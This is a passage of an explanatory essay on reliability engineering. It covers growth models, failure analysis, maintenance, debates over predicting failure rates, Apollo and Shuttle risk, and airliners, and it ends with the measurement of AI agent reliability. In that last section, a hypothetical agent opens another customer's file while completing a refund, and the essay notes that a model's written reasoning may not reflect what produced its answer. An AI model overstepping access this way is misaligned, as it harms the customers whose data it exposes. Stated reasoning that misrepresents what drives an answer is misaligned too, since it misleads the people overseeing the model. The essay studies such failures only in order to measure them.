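To estimate b when a test ends at its last failure, engineers can divide the number of failures by the sum of ln(T/tᵢ), where tᵢ is the time of each failure and T is the length of the test. The improving machine described earlier failed at 10, 30, 70, 150 and 300 hours, so its b is 5/7.85, or 0.64. The deteriorating one, with the same intervals in reverse order, has a b of 4.6. Five failures are too few to estimate b precisely for either machine.

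A plausible explanation for the line is that the most frequent failures usually appear first, so the first fixes help most and later ones take longer to find. With b at 0.6, doubling the MTBF takes 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as much testing. The coffee machine would reach an MTBF of 100 hours after about 4,900 hours of testing and 200 hours after about 27,900.

### No fixes, no growth

Testing improves a product only if engineers remove the causes of failure it reveals. The growth curve describes a period in which they kept doing this, but they may run out of money, or the remaining faults may be too difficult to fix. If they stop after 1,000 hours, ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a software manual, recommends assuming that failures continue at the rate reached by then. On that assumption, the manufacturer should expect about 170 failures over the next 9,000 hours, instead of the 94 predicted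 by the growth curve.

The National Research Council also objects that the power law makes reliability rise smoothly, even while nobody changes the design, whereas it actually rises in steps when engineers introduce fixes. A newer model therefore treats each failure mode separately. Suppose the coffee machine's rate of 0.019 failures per hour consists of 0.008 from jams, 0.006 from leaks and 0.005 from causes that the manufacturer considers too expensive to remove. If the fixes prevent 80 per cent of the jams and leaks, the rate falls to 0.0078 and the MTBF rises to 128 hours. If they prevent only half, the MTBF rises to 83 hours. Experts often have to guess this percentage, and the calculation leaves out any failure modes that haven't appeared yet.

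Both models assume that test conditions stay the same. If engineers remove faults in a cool laboratory and then move the machines to a hot kitchen, the MTBF may fall even though the machines have fewer faults. A typical US Army plan allows for some of this drop by aiming for an MTBF of 90 hours at the end of development, to achieve 81 hours in a realistic test and meet a requirement of 65.

The Council considered growth models reasonable for planning how much to test and, if their assumptions hold, for estimating current reliability. It did not support using them to forecast reliability without thorough validation, which it expected would usually show that the forecasts fail beyond the very near future.

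### Defence systems that missed their targets

Many American defence programmes never reached the reliability they had planned. The National Research Council reports that half of 52 systems that the Pentagon's testing office evaluated between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds. The Defense Department cancelled none of them, and all went into full production.

By one count, 30 per cent of 170 systems since 1985 had not demonstrated the required reliability. The Defense Department estimated that only 41 per cent of operational tests of its largest programmes met their reliability requirements between 1985 and 1990, and only 20 per cent between 1996 and 2000. The two counts cover different groups of systems, so they don't give a single failure rate, but the problem was clearly common and appears to have grown in the 1990s.

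Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, blamed mid-1990s reforms that abolished many military standards, reduced central oversight of reliability and cut staff. These reforms can explain only part of the decline by 2000, because large weapons take many years to develop and engineers had probably designed many of those systems earlier.

The Council's own explanation is that the department relied on testing complete systems to correct poor designs, while successful commercial companies made the first design reliable. Relying on testing is expensive because a poor first design needs much more of it. According to the growth curve, if the coffee machine's prototypes had failed twice as often from the start (a = 1 instead of 0.5), they would have needed about 5,700 hours of testing instead of 1,000 to reach an MTBF of 53 hours. Companies also have a stronger incentive to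 get the design right, because they pay for warranty repairs and lose customers. The government commits to buying large numbers of a weapon before its faults become obvious, so it bears most of the cost.

Poor reliability can cost a lot of money. After seven years of producing the F-22A fighter, the Air Force needed an unplanned $400 million, partly to make the aircraft meet its basic reliability requirements. A former director of the testing office estimated that increasing the mean time to failure of one type of Seahawk helicopter by 2.4 hours would have saved $592 million over 20 years.

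### One flooded kitchen

Once the coffee machine is on sale, the manufacturer learns about failures from its customers. Its engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) to make sure that each report leads to a fix that works. If a machine floods an office kitchen, for example, they record the failure, find its cause, correct it and check that the correction works.

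1. The repair technician reports that the water valve stuck open after 9,000 cups, notes that the local water is hard, and sends back the valve.
2. The laboratory runs the valve and sees it stick again, which confirms that the technician replaced the right part.
3. An engineer cuts the valve open and finds limescale around the plunger, the part that moves to shut off the water. The water filter had stopped working because the machine asks for a new one after a fixed number of cups, however hard the water is.
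4. The engineer searches the records and finds that 12 of 200 machines in hard-water areas flooded in their first year, compared with none of 600 elsewhere.
5. The designers change the software to take account of water hardness and redesign the valve.
6. The laboratory tests the new design in hard water.
7. The manufacturer updates the machines already in use and closes the report when the floods stop.

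In the sixth step, the laboratory has to test enough machines to show whether the changes worked. If they made no difference, each machine in hard water would still have a 6 per cent chance of flooding within a year, and the chance that none of 49 machines flooded would be 0.94^49, or about 5 per cent. A year without a flood among 49 machines is fairly strong evidence that the new design is better. At ten times the usual number of cups a day, the test would take five weeks, provided that limescale buildup depends on the amount of water used and not on time.

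The process fails if the technician throws the old valve away, or if a manager closes the report as soon as the designers propose a change. O'Connor and Kleyner include FRACAS in their chapters on both testing and manufacturing, because engineers can follow up prototype failures and factory defects in the same way.

### Where statistics helps

Engineers can use statistics to help decide which failures to investigate, which fix to choose and whether the factory is still making the part correctly, but they can't use it to discover that limescale blocks a valve.

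Engineers often rank causes by how many failures they produce, a method called Pareto analysis. Suppose the manufacturer received 60 failure reports in the first year, of which 21 were grinder jams, 12 were stuck valves, 9 were leaking hoses and 18 had various other causes. Jams are the most common, but if a jam costs £40 to repair and a flood from a stuck valve costs £1,500, the jams cost £840 in total and the floods £18,000. Unlike the RPN, this multiplication has a clear meaning, because pounds are equal units. Records can also improve the ratings in an FMEA. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* uses a radiotherapy clinic's quality-control data to estimate the occurrence and detection ratings, which experts usually supply from memory.

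Designed experiments help engineers choose between fixes. Suppose the designers can add a strainer to the valve, fit a stronger spring, or do both. They test several valves of each design, including the original, in hard water and in random order, so that a gradual change in the water isn't mistaken for an effect of the design. On average, the original valve sticks after 9,000 cups, the one with the stronger spring after 11,000, the one with the strainer after 12,000 and the one with both after 24,000. Anyone who tested each change only on its own would expect about 14,000 cups from the combination and might decide it wasn't worth the money. In the preface to his third edition, O'Connor stressed that engineers should use such experiments to prevent problems as well as to solve them.

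Control charts help the factory keep the improvement. Suppose the new valve needs a gap of 0.20 millimetres around its plunger, and the gap varies from valve to valve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average gap of four valves then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so Shewhart's limits, set three standard deviations either side of the target, are 0.17 and 0.23. If four valves average 0.16, the inspector can look for a worn tool months before any of them sticks in a customer's kitchen.

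### Maintenance that starts from the consequences

Maintenance can cause failures as well as prevent them. The airline records described earlier gave little support for overhauling most components at a fixed age, and AviationPros' *MSG-3, The Intelligent Maintenance* reports that overhauls made some equipment less reliable.

Nowlan and Heap called their alternative reliability-centred maintenance. Planners first ask what happens if an item fails, and schedule work only if it would prevent the failure or reduce its consequences at a reasonable cost. Techniques de l'Ingénieur describes the approach as the first method to consider consequences from the outset. Planners often start from an FMEA, which lists the failures and their effects.

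The coffee machine's parts would need different treatment:

- The grinder's blades wear out steadily, so the technician replaces them after a fixed number of cups.
- The valve closes more slowly as limescale builds up, so the technician measures its closing time and cleans it only when necessary.
- The display fails without warning and does no harm, so the owner waits until it breaks.
- The boiler's fuse can be defective for years without anyone noticing, so the technician has to check it.

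If 2 per cent of fuses become defective each year and the technician checks them annually, about 1 per cent are defective at any time. With a check every five years, the figure is about 5 per cent. Checking does not make the fuses more reliable than their design allows. If 1 per cent is too high, the manufacturer must check more often, find a better fuse or add a second one.

The method greatly reduced routine work at the airlines. According to AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47*, the original maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 required scheduled overhauls of 339 items, while the one for the larger and more complex DC-10 required seven. The DC-10 programme did not schedule overhauls even for the engines. Structural inspections in the first 20,000 hours of operation took 4 million hours of labour for the DC-8 and 66,000 for the Boeing 747. Reliability-centred maintenance probably doesn't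 account for the whole reduction, because the DC-10 and 747 were also newer designs.

When a new aircraft enters service, nobody knows how its parts will age, so planners have to revise the first maintenance schedule as evidence accumulates. The British military guide *JAP(D) 100C-22* calls this age exploration. For parts whose failure isn't dangerous, planners can learn from failures in service. They can't wait for safety-critical parts such as wings to fail, and good maintenance leaves almost no such failures to analyse. For these parts, the guide relies on controlled tests and on studying the unexpected events that do occur.

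## The argument that reliability is not only a statistical matter

Engineers can add a fuse to a boiler or a strainer to a valve without knowing how often the machine fails. Some conclude from this that their profession calculates too much. The best known are Patrick O'Connor and Albertyn Barnard, a South African reliability consultant. They make two claims that are easy to confuse: that statistics alone doesn't make products reliable and, more radically, that the uncertainty about failure rates is so great that it largely invalidates attempts to predict them.

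Few engineers would dispute the modest claim, since counting failures doesn't make a part stronger. But if the radical claim is true, many contracts, warranties and safety requirements depend on figures that nobody can calculate.

### What O'Connor and Barnard say

O'Connor's 1985 attack on the "numbers game" still left room for quantitative methods, but he later became harsher. In *reliability-past, present, and future* (2000), he calls most of the methods that reliability and quality specialists have developed misleading and ineffective.

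Barnard (2016), in *Reliability Engineering*, traces the emphasis on mathematics to the vacuum tube. Many electronic parts in the vacuum tube era wore out or left the factory defective, so engineers came to believe that every part has a failure rate and that failed parts cause all system failures. He quotes Raymond Hollis, who wrote in 1965 that statistical techniques were necessary for reliability but "insufficient and inadequate". Barnard goes further than Hollis and defines reliability as the absence of failures. In his view, every failure has a cause, usually somebody's mistake, and people can prevent anything that has a cause.

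That last step is questionable because even if each failure is preventable once someone has thought of it, it doesn't follow that engineers can think of them all in time. After the coffee machine flooded a kitchen, it was obvious that its software should have allowed for hard water, but beforehand this was one of hundreds of things that might have gone wrong. O'Connor acknowledges in the chapter on Reliabilityweb that engineers can rarely anticipate every cause. A buyer also can't use Barnard's definition to choose between two new kettles, since neither has failed yet.

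The textbook by O'Connor and Kleyner opens with contrasting quotations. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Alan Stuart wrote that no statistical relationship, however strong, can establish a causal connection. The physicist Max Born wrote that we can judge whether a causal relationship exists in a particular case only by applying the laws of chance. The flooded kitchen illustrates both points. An engineer had to cut the valve open to find the limescale, but needed the comparison between hard-water and soft-water areas to know that the limescale mattered.

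### Old failure rates and new products

One argument that reliability is not only a statistical matter is that a failure rate describes a past design, made in a particular way and used under particular conditions. O'Connor argues that past data can't support a credible forecast unless the forecaster also considers design changes, the training of maintenance staff and unforeseeable production problems.

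Statisticians have a partial answer. A hierarchical model treats the failure rates of several similar products as different but related, so that the records of all of them help to estimate the rate of each. Suppose the kettle manufacturer's earlier models failed at an average rate of 4 per cent a year, with a standard deviation between models of 2 percentage points. If the spread follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for unknown rates, this knowledge has the same weight as 4 failures in 100 kettle-years. A new model then fails 5 times in its first 50 kettle-years. Its own record suggests a rate of 10 per cent, but the combined estimate is

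(4 + 5)/(100 + 50) = 0.06, or 6 per cent

If the new model continues to fail at 10 per cent a year, the estimate moves towards that figure. After 40 failures in 400 kettle-years, the estimate is 44/500, or 8.8 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the new kettle is comparable to the old ones. If it has a new type of heating element, an engineer has to judge how relevant the earlier models still are, which can't be worked out from the formula. But O'Connor's objection doesn't rule out forecasts that take such changes into account. *Reliability Prediction and Modelling*, a chapter in his textbook with Kleyner, accepts the known reliability of an existing system as a reasonable starting point for its successor.

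Amer and Long's forecasts for the Backblaze drives offer some evidence that this can work, since their ranges held up well once they allowed for good and bad years. However, the forecasts covered new years for a large fleet of drives, not the first year of an untried product.

### Small changes, large errors

O'Connor argues that reliability figures are so uncertain because failures come from the extremes of load and strength, where data are scarce. A slightly different steel could lower the average strength of the toolbox brackets by 8 per cent, which would make a break in an emergency stop about ten times as likely.

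Barnard concedes that wear-out is easier to predict. According to excerpts from his work in Electronic Design's *Book Review* (2015), the only valid reliability predictions concern wear-out from well-understood mechanisms. For example, if a bracket's fatigue life is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the force, an 8 per cent increase in force shortens the life by about a third. A designer who ignored the increase would overestimate the typical lifetime, but not by a factor of ten.

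This works for the age at which most brackets fail, but not for the few that fail early. Suppose their lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 5, which means that most fail at around the same age. Shortening the characteristic life by a third multiplies the small share that fails in the first year by almost seven. O'Connor is less confident than Barnard about wear-out for a related reason. He writes that as items weaken, their strengths vary more, which makes their lives hard to predict accurately.

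The size of the error depends on the question. A maintenance planner who wants to know when to replace most of the brackets needs much less precision than a safety engineer who wants to know whether one in 10,000 will break this year.

### Predicting a failure or preventing it

Barnard argues that anyone who claims to predict reliability must know what will fail and when, and he asks why they wouldn't use that knowledge to prevent the failure. He applies this argument particularly to electronics. His talk "Why you cannot predict electronic product reliability" won an award at a reliability conference in 2012, according to his firm, Lambda Consulting.

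The argument works against predictions based on the physics of failure, such as that a 10-ampere switch will weld shut at 13 amperes. It works less well against statistical predictions, which don't identify the items that will fail. A town that replaces about 500 street lamps every year can order next year's supply without knowing which lamps will go out. Engineers also can't always remove a failure mechanism they understand. A coffee grinder's blades wear because they grind coffee, and O'Connor himself lists light bulbs and turbine blades as intrinsically unreliable components.

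Even when engineers can remove a cause of failure, they have to decide whether doing so is worth the money. O'Connor and Barnard both call a curve common in textbooks misleading. It shows prevention costs rising with reliability while failure costs fall, so that the total is lowest at some reliability below 100 per cent. O'Connor says that if engineers compare the cost of removing each cause with the cost of doing nothing, they nearly always find that total costs keep falling as reliability improves. Barnard adds that the curve ignores the value of a good reputation and of the time engineers could spend on new products instead of repairs.

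But that comparison needs a failure rate. Suppose the manufacturer can fit 10,000 coffee machines with a better hose for £2 each, and each leak costs £80. The new hoses cost £20,000, so they pay for themselves if they prevent leaks in at least 250 machines, or 2.5 per cent. If engineers expect 10 per cent of the old hoses to leak and the new ones to prevent nearly all leaks, their estimate could be three times too high and the change would still save money. If they expect 3 per cent, they need better evidence. A very uncertain estimate can therefore be good enough if it is far from the rate at which the decision would change.

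O'Connor gives a military example of a decision that can't wait for perfect reliability. If a missile sometimes fails, planners have to deploy more of them. If failures are independent, three missiles with a reliability of 0.9 give a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one works, but reaching that chance takes six missiles if their reliability is 0.7. SaRS's *Reliability Predictions*, a chapter of a British defence manual, includes sections on why reliability is never known until the end of a product's life cycle and why decisions require predictions anyway.

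### Targets and optimism

Barnard also complains that numerical targets distract engineers from the causes of failure. He says that when a customer sets a numerical requirement and the developer has to show compliance, reliability work almost always turns into a numbers game in which engineers adjust their assumptions until they get the answer they want. The handbook makes this easy, as the quality factor for the vehicle radio's filters showed. The wide gaps that Peter and colleagues found between predicted and measured MTBFs are consistent with Barnard's complaint, although bad data could also have caused them.

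Barnard advises engineers to avoid both reliability prediction and reliability demonstration during development. This advice is hard to reconcile with his own criterion for a worthwhile activity, which is that it either leads to an improvement or reduces uncertainty by confirming that a failure mode is absent or improbable. A demonstration test can provide that confirmation, and engineers need statistics to know how improbable the failure mode is.

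Without numbers, engineers may also react to every chance fluctuation. Accendo Reliability, a website for practitioners, gives this danger as a reason for using statistics. Suppose a factory receives four failure reports in an average month and then receives eight. If the reports are independent, chance alone produces eight or more in about one month in 20. Even if nothing has changed, the factory therefore has almost an even chance of at least one such month in a year. A manager who demanded a redesign each time would waste a lot of money.

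Targets also make it harder to hide disappointing results. Without reliability thresholds, the National Research Council could not have reported that many American defence systems had missed them. But the Defense Department bought the systems anyway, so a target achieves little unless someone is willing to act when a product misses it.

### Apollo and the 5 per cent estimate

NASA used Barnard's approach during Apollo, before he described it. In the early 1960s General Electric calculated that NASA had a less than 5 per cent chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them back safely. According to a 1989 article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch in *IEEE Spectrum*, NASA's leaders feared that publishing such figures would do irreparable harm and stopped the probability studies. NASA relied instead on failure mode and effects analysis, extensive testing and careful design. Will Willoughby,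 head of reliability and safety during Apollo, told Bell and Esch that statistics "have no place in engineering anywhere".

NASA later attempted seven landings and succeeded in six. If each attempt had had a 5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million. The estimate was plainly wrong for the spacecraft that flew. It may have been less wrong for the early design that General Electric analysed, which engineers spent the rest of the decade changing. This supports O'Connor's point that engineers, unlike actuaries, can change what they are counting.

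The landings don't show that Apollo was safe, however. Nine crews flew to the Moon and all returned. If the risk of losing a crew had been 28 per cent on every flight, all nine would still have returned about one time in 20. Three other astronauts died in January 1967, when fire broke out in their capsule during a ground test.

Engineers who looked for the causes of failures also missed some. Apollo 13 could not land on the Moon in April 1970 because an oxygen tank exploded on the way there. The tank's heater had safety switches rated for 28 volts, but the equipment at the launch site supplied 65 volts. During a procedure to empty the tank before launch, the switches welded shut, and the heater grew hot enough to damage the insulation on nearby wires. The kettle with the 10-ampere switch failed in almost exactly the same way. Engineers working from the failure rates of parts would probably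 have missed the problem too, because they would have assumed that the designers had chosen suitable switches.

Spare capacity helped when engineers had not found the cause of a failure. On the same flight, one of the five engines on the rocket's second stage shut down about two minutes early, and the other four burned longer to compensate. O'Connor uses this stage as an example of redundancy, but writes that it had six engines and that none ever failed.

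### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA still distrusted probability studies when it developed the Space Shuttle, but its officials quoted a probability of failure anyway. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the January 1986 loss of Challenger. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

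Feynman checked the managers' figure with simple counting. Of about 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's boosters, 121 had failed, or one in 24. Allowing for the lessons of early mistakes, he suggested a rate of one in 50 for a mature rocket. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. O'Connor distrusts this kind of estimate because it applies the failure rate of old rockets to a new one, but it was much more accurate than the judgement of NASA's managers.

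Feynman also criticised a misuse of the safety factor. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a rubber seal in a booster. Some officials took comfort in what they called a safety factor of three, because the seal would have failed only if the burn had gone three times as deep. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seal to burn at all, so the damage showed that something was wrong. It gave reason to worry both about the cause, which is an engineering question, and about how much the depth might vary, which is a statistical one.

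NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster, or one in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and about 39 per cent at the engineers' rate.

After Challenger, NASA returned to probabilistic risk analysis. A 1995 study by the contractor SAIC estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 131 per flight, within a factor of two of the final loss rate. Two losses are too few to show how accurate the estimate was, but even an estimate wrong by a factor of ten would be enough to reject a figure of one in 100,000.

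These studies could also guide maintenance. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the tiles that protected the Shuttle from heat during re-entry. They found that about 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for about 85 per cent of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors could start with those. They also considered the danger of insulation breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the tiles. A piece of this insulation did destroy Columbia, but it struck a panel on the front edge of the wing, which was not a tile and was outside their study.

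Near the end of the Shuttle programme, Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA used 30 years of experience to estimate the risk of its earlier flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) put the risk at roughly one in ten for the first flights and one in 90 for the last. If the risk had been one in ten on each of the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster, the chance of completing them all safely would have been only 8 per cent. Either NASA was lucky or the retrospective figure is somewhat too high. The analysts also already knew what had destroyed two Shuttles, so their result is not a successful prediction.

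Hamlin and colleagues found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It dropped in steps, mostly when NASA redesigned equipment after the two accidents. This is good evidence for the modest claim, because successful flights alone did little to make the Shuttle safer. The Shuttle is weaker support for the radical claim, because the least accurate figure came from NASA's managers, who had not calculated it from failure data.

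### Why airliners are so reliable

The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, and the world's airlines make that many flights in about two minutes. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed was about one in 13.7 million per flight in 2018–2022, compared with one in 350,000 in 1968–1977. Manufacturers achieved this even though no test can demonstrate a rate as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

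John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, tries to answer this in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that tests and calculations can't establish such extreme reliability because they always differ from real use, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. Sometimes a reasonable judgement is wrong. He calls the resulting disasters rational accidents because they can happen without anyone being careless.

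His best-known example is a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in April 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had pressurised a section of fuselage 150,000 times without serious cracking, and the aircraft had made fewer than 90,000 flights. But it had spent 19 years making short trips in salty air, and the glue between its metal panels had failed. Small cracks then grew at many rivets and joined up. Boeing had expected any large crack to stop at a reinforcing strip and release the pressure safely.

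Downer attributes the reliability of airliners to experience more than to calculation. Thousands of similar aircraft fly for decades, so rare faults eventually appear. Investigators study every serious accident and many lesser incidents, and manufacturers and regulators then change designs, inspections and training. After the accident in Hawaii, for example, airlines began to inspect old aircraft much more thoroughly. Manufacturers also change their designs slowly, so most lessons from one aircraft still apply to the next. The coffee machine's manufacturer also used failures to make corrections, but the whole airliner industry has done this for some 70 years.

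Concorde's fleet was too small for its safety record to be strong statistical evidence. The aircraft had flown roughly 80,000 times without a fatal accident before one crashed near Paris in July 2000. By the rule of three, that record could not rule out a rate of one fatal crash in 27,000 flights, which would be terrible for an airliner.

New designs provide evidence both for and against Downer's account. The Airbus A320, which replaced mechanical flight controls with computers, had three fatal crashes in its first four years of service and a very good record afterwards. Downer would expect this from a large design change, although investigators mostly blamed the crews and the way they used the new cockpit. The Boeing 787 is harder for him to explain. About half of its structure by weight is carbon-fibre composite instead of metal, yet it flew for more than 13 years before its first fatal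 accident, in 2025. Analysis and ground testing may therefore contribute more than he allows.

Keeping a design stable can also cause trouble. Boeing wanted its 737 MAX to handle like earlier 737s, partly so that pilots would need little new training, and added software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a correction the fault could cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. Despite this estimate, it let the aircraft keep flying with a warning to pilots, relying on them to manage the risk while Boeing worked on new software.

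Another objection to giving experience nearly all the credit is that requirements such as one failure in a billion hours have made designers add backups and look for shared causes of failure, even though nobody can verify the figure. Nobody has built a comparable fleet without such requirements, so it's impossible to tell from the history of aviation how much they improved safety and how much learning from accidents did.

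Downer's conclusion matters most for technologies whose engineers can't learn from experience in the same way. He argues that nuclear reactors are too few and too varied, and their accidents too serious, for anyone to know that they are as safe as their designers calculate. Nuclear regulators disagree in practice, since they use calculated probabilities of a core melt to judge designs. They can also draw on about 20,000 reactor-years of experience with power reactors worldwide. But the designers of some newer reactors calculate less than one core melt in a million reactor-years. By the rule of three, confirming that from experience would take 3 million reactor-years without a melt, or almost 7,000 years for a fleet of 440 reactors.

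## Measuring how often AI systems fail

AI systems accumulate operating experience much faster than nuclear reactors. A popular chatbot answers millions of questions a day, so its developer doesn't have to wait thousands of years to see a rare failure. But developers seldom publish a failure rate. They mostly publish benchmark scores, which give a model's average accuracy on a fixed set of test tasks.

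Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write answers to requests. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or code editor, to carry out a task in many steps.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Suppose a customer-service agent completes 90 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an average like this measures capability rather than reliability. A claim about reliability also needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks or hours.

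Benchmarks commonly count a task as complete if the final result is correct. Pan and colleagues would also count it as a failure if the agent reached that result in an unacceptable way, such as by opening another customer's file before refunding the right amount. An agent that reached the right answer by invalid reasoning would also have failed, although this is hard to check because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. Pan and colleagues count it as a success if the agent detects that it lacks information and refers the case to a person. An agent that referred every case would therefore be perfectly reliable, so a buyer also needs to know how many cases the staff will have to handle.

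Xingyu Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the same AI agent can be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another. Suppose an agent resolves 99 per cent of refund requests and 81 per cent of technical problems. It would score 90 per cent on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. Its success rate would be 98 per cent at a shop where 95 per cent of requests concern refunds, and 83 per cent at an internet provider where 10 per cent do. The chance of handling 20 requests without a failure would be 68 per cent at the shop and 2 per cent at the internet provider.

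Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define the reliability of a language model as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failing. Their calculation assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. An agent that remembers earlier tasks can carry a mistake from one to the next, so its failures may cluster.

Benchmark designers often choose difficult tasks, which help to find faults but not to estimate how often users will encounter them. Zhao describes Adams's study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten. Designers can weight the results by how common each kind of task is, but this helps only if the model behaves the same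 way in tests as in use.

Most published incident reports lack any measure of exposure. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled on a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Such failures happen, but nobody can calculate their rate without knowing how many customers asked the chatbot about fares. Pan and colleagues therefore use collections of incidents only to classify causes.

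### Disengagements per mile

Driverless cars are an exception, because companies testing them on California's roads reported both their mileage and their disengagements, the times a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
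| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's only about 98,000.

To estimate the trends, Pan and colleagues assumed that each month's count has a Poisson distribution, with a mean proportional to the miles driven, and that the rate changes by a constant percentage each month. Under this model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Waymo runs from a fall of 4.2 per cent a month to almost exactly no change, so the improvement was already doubtful. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but Waymo's monthly counts had about twice that variance. Allowing for the extra variation multiplies the standard error by √2.03, which widens the interval to between a fall of 5.1 per cent a month and a rise of 1.0 per cent.

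Over two years, that range covers anything from a 72 per cent fall to a 28 per cent rise, so we can't tell from the data whether Waymo's cars improved. Pan and colleagues recommend continued monitoring rather than claiming progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show a clear improvement after the same correction. The extra variation resembles the variation between good and bad years in the disk-drive records, and it could come from changes in routes or in the mix of cars.

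Disengagements are also a rather poor measure of failure. A test driver may take over when the car would have coped, and dangerous behaviour doesn't count if nobody takes over. A company could lower its disengagement rate by telling its drivers to intervene less.

No records of even this quality exist for AI agents. Pan and colleagues call for a public repository that lists each failure with the amount of use, the software version and the tools involved. Until one exists, researchers have to rely on running agents repeatedly on the same tasks.

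### Eight successes in a row

An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks has a 0.9^8, or 43 per cent, chance of completing eight different tasks chosen at random, if the outcomes are independent. The chance of completing a single task eight times in a row can be very different. If the agent always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth, it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding all eight times on a task chosen at random. Someone who needs the same report every morning would much prefer this agent to one that fails at random, because a single trial shows whether it can do the job.

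Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that an agent always completes or always fails, and 0 for one it completes half the time. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on every task scores (0.9 − 0.1)², or 0.64, while one that always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth scores 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. The score is also somewhat too high when there are few runs. With five attempts, a task with a 50 per cent chance of success would score 0.2 on average rather than 0.

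Real agents fall between the extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reports results for a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, its accuracy would be 50 per cent and its outcome consistency about 0.67.

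Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For robustness, they rephrase the instructions, make tools fail or rearrange the data, then divide the agent's accuracy under these conditions by its accuracy under normal ones. An agent whose accuracy drops from 90 to 72 per cent would score 0.8. For predictability, they compare the agent's stated confidence with its results. An agent that claims to be 80 per cent sure should be right in about 80 per cent of cases.

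One study tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, even as models became more capable. Its overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The score excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the rest of the time would get a good average. The score is useful for comparing models, but a buyer can't use it to calculate how many failures to expect in a month, and a different weighting could make the improvement look larger or smaller.

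### Longer tasks and Ord's half-life

Agents also fail more often on longer tasks. To measure this, METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person, and then has agents attempt them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. For each agent they fit a curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person and β is the steepness of the curve. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

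Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler model. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success is then exp(−λt), as for a component with a constant hazard rate, and its 50 per cent horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon is

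ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32

of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon is 0.0145 of it. An agent with an even chance on one-hour tasks could therefore do only 52-second tasks with 99 per cent reliability.

A constant hazard would make sense if a task consisted of many steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task, as in a series system. It would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Given how noisy the data were, the ratio of 0.25 is close to the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts.

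### Claude Opus 4.5 and the missing hour

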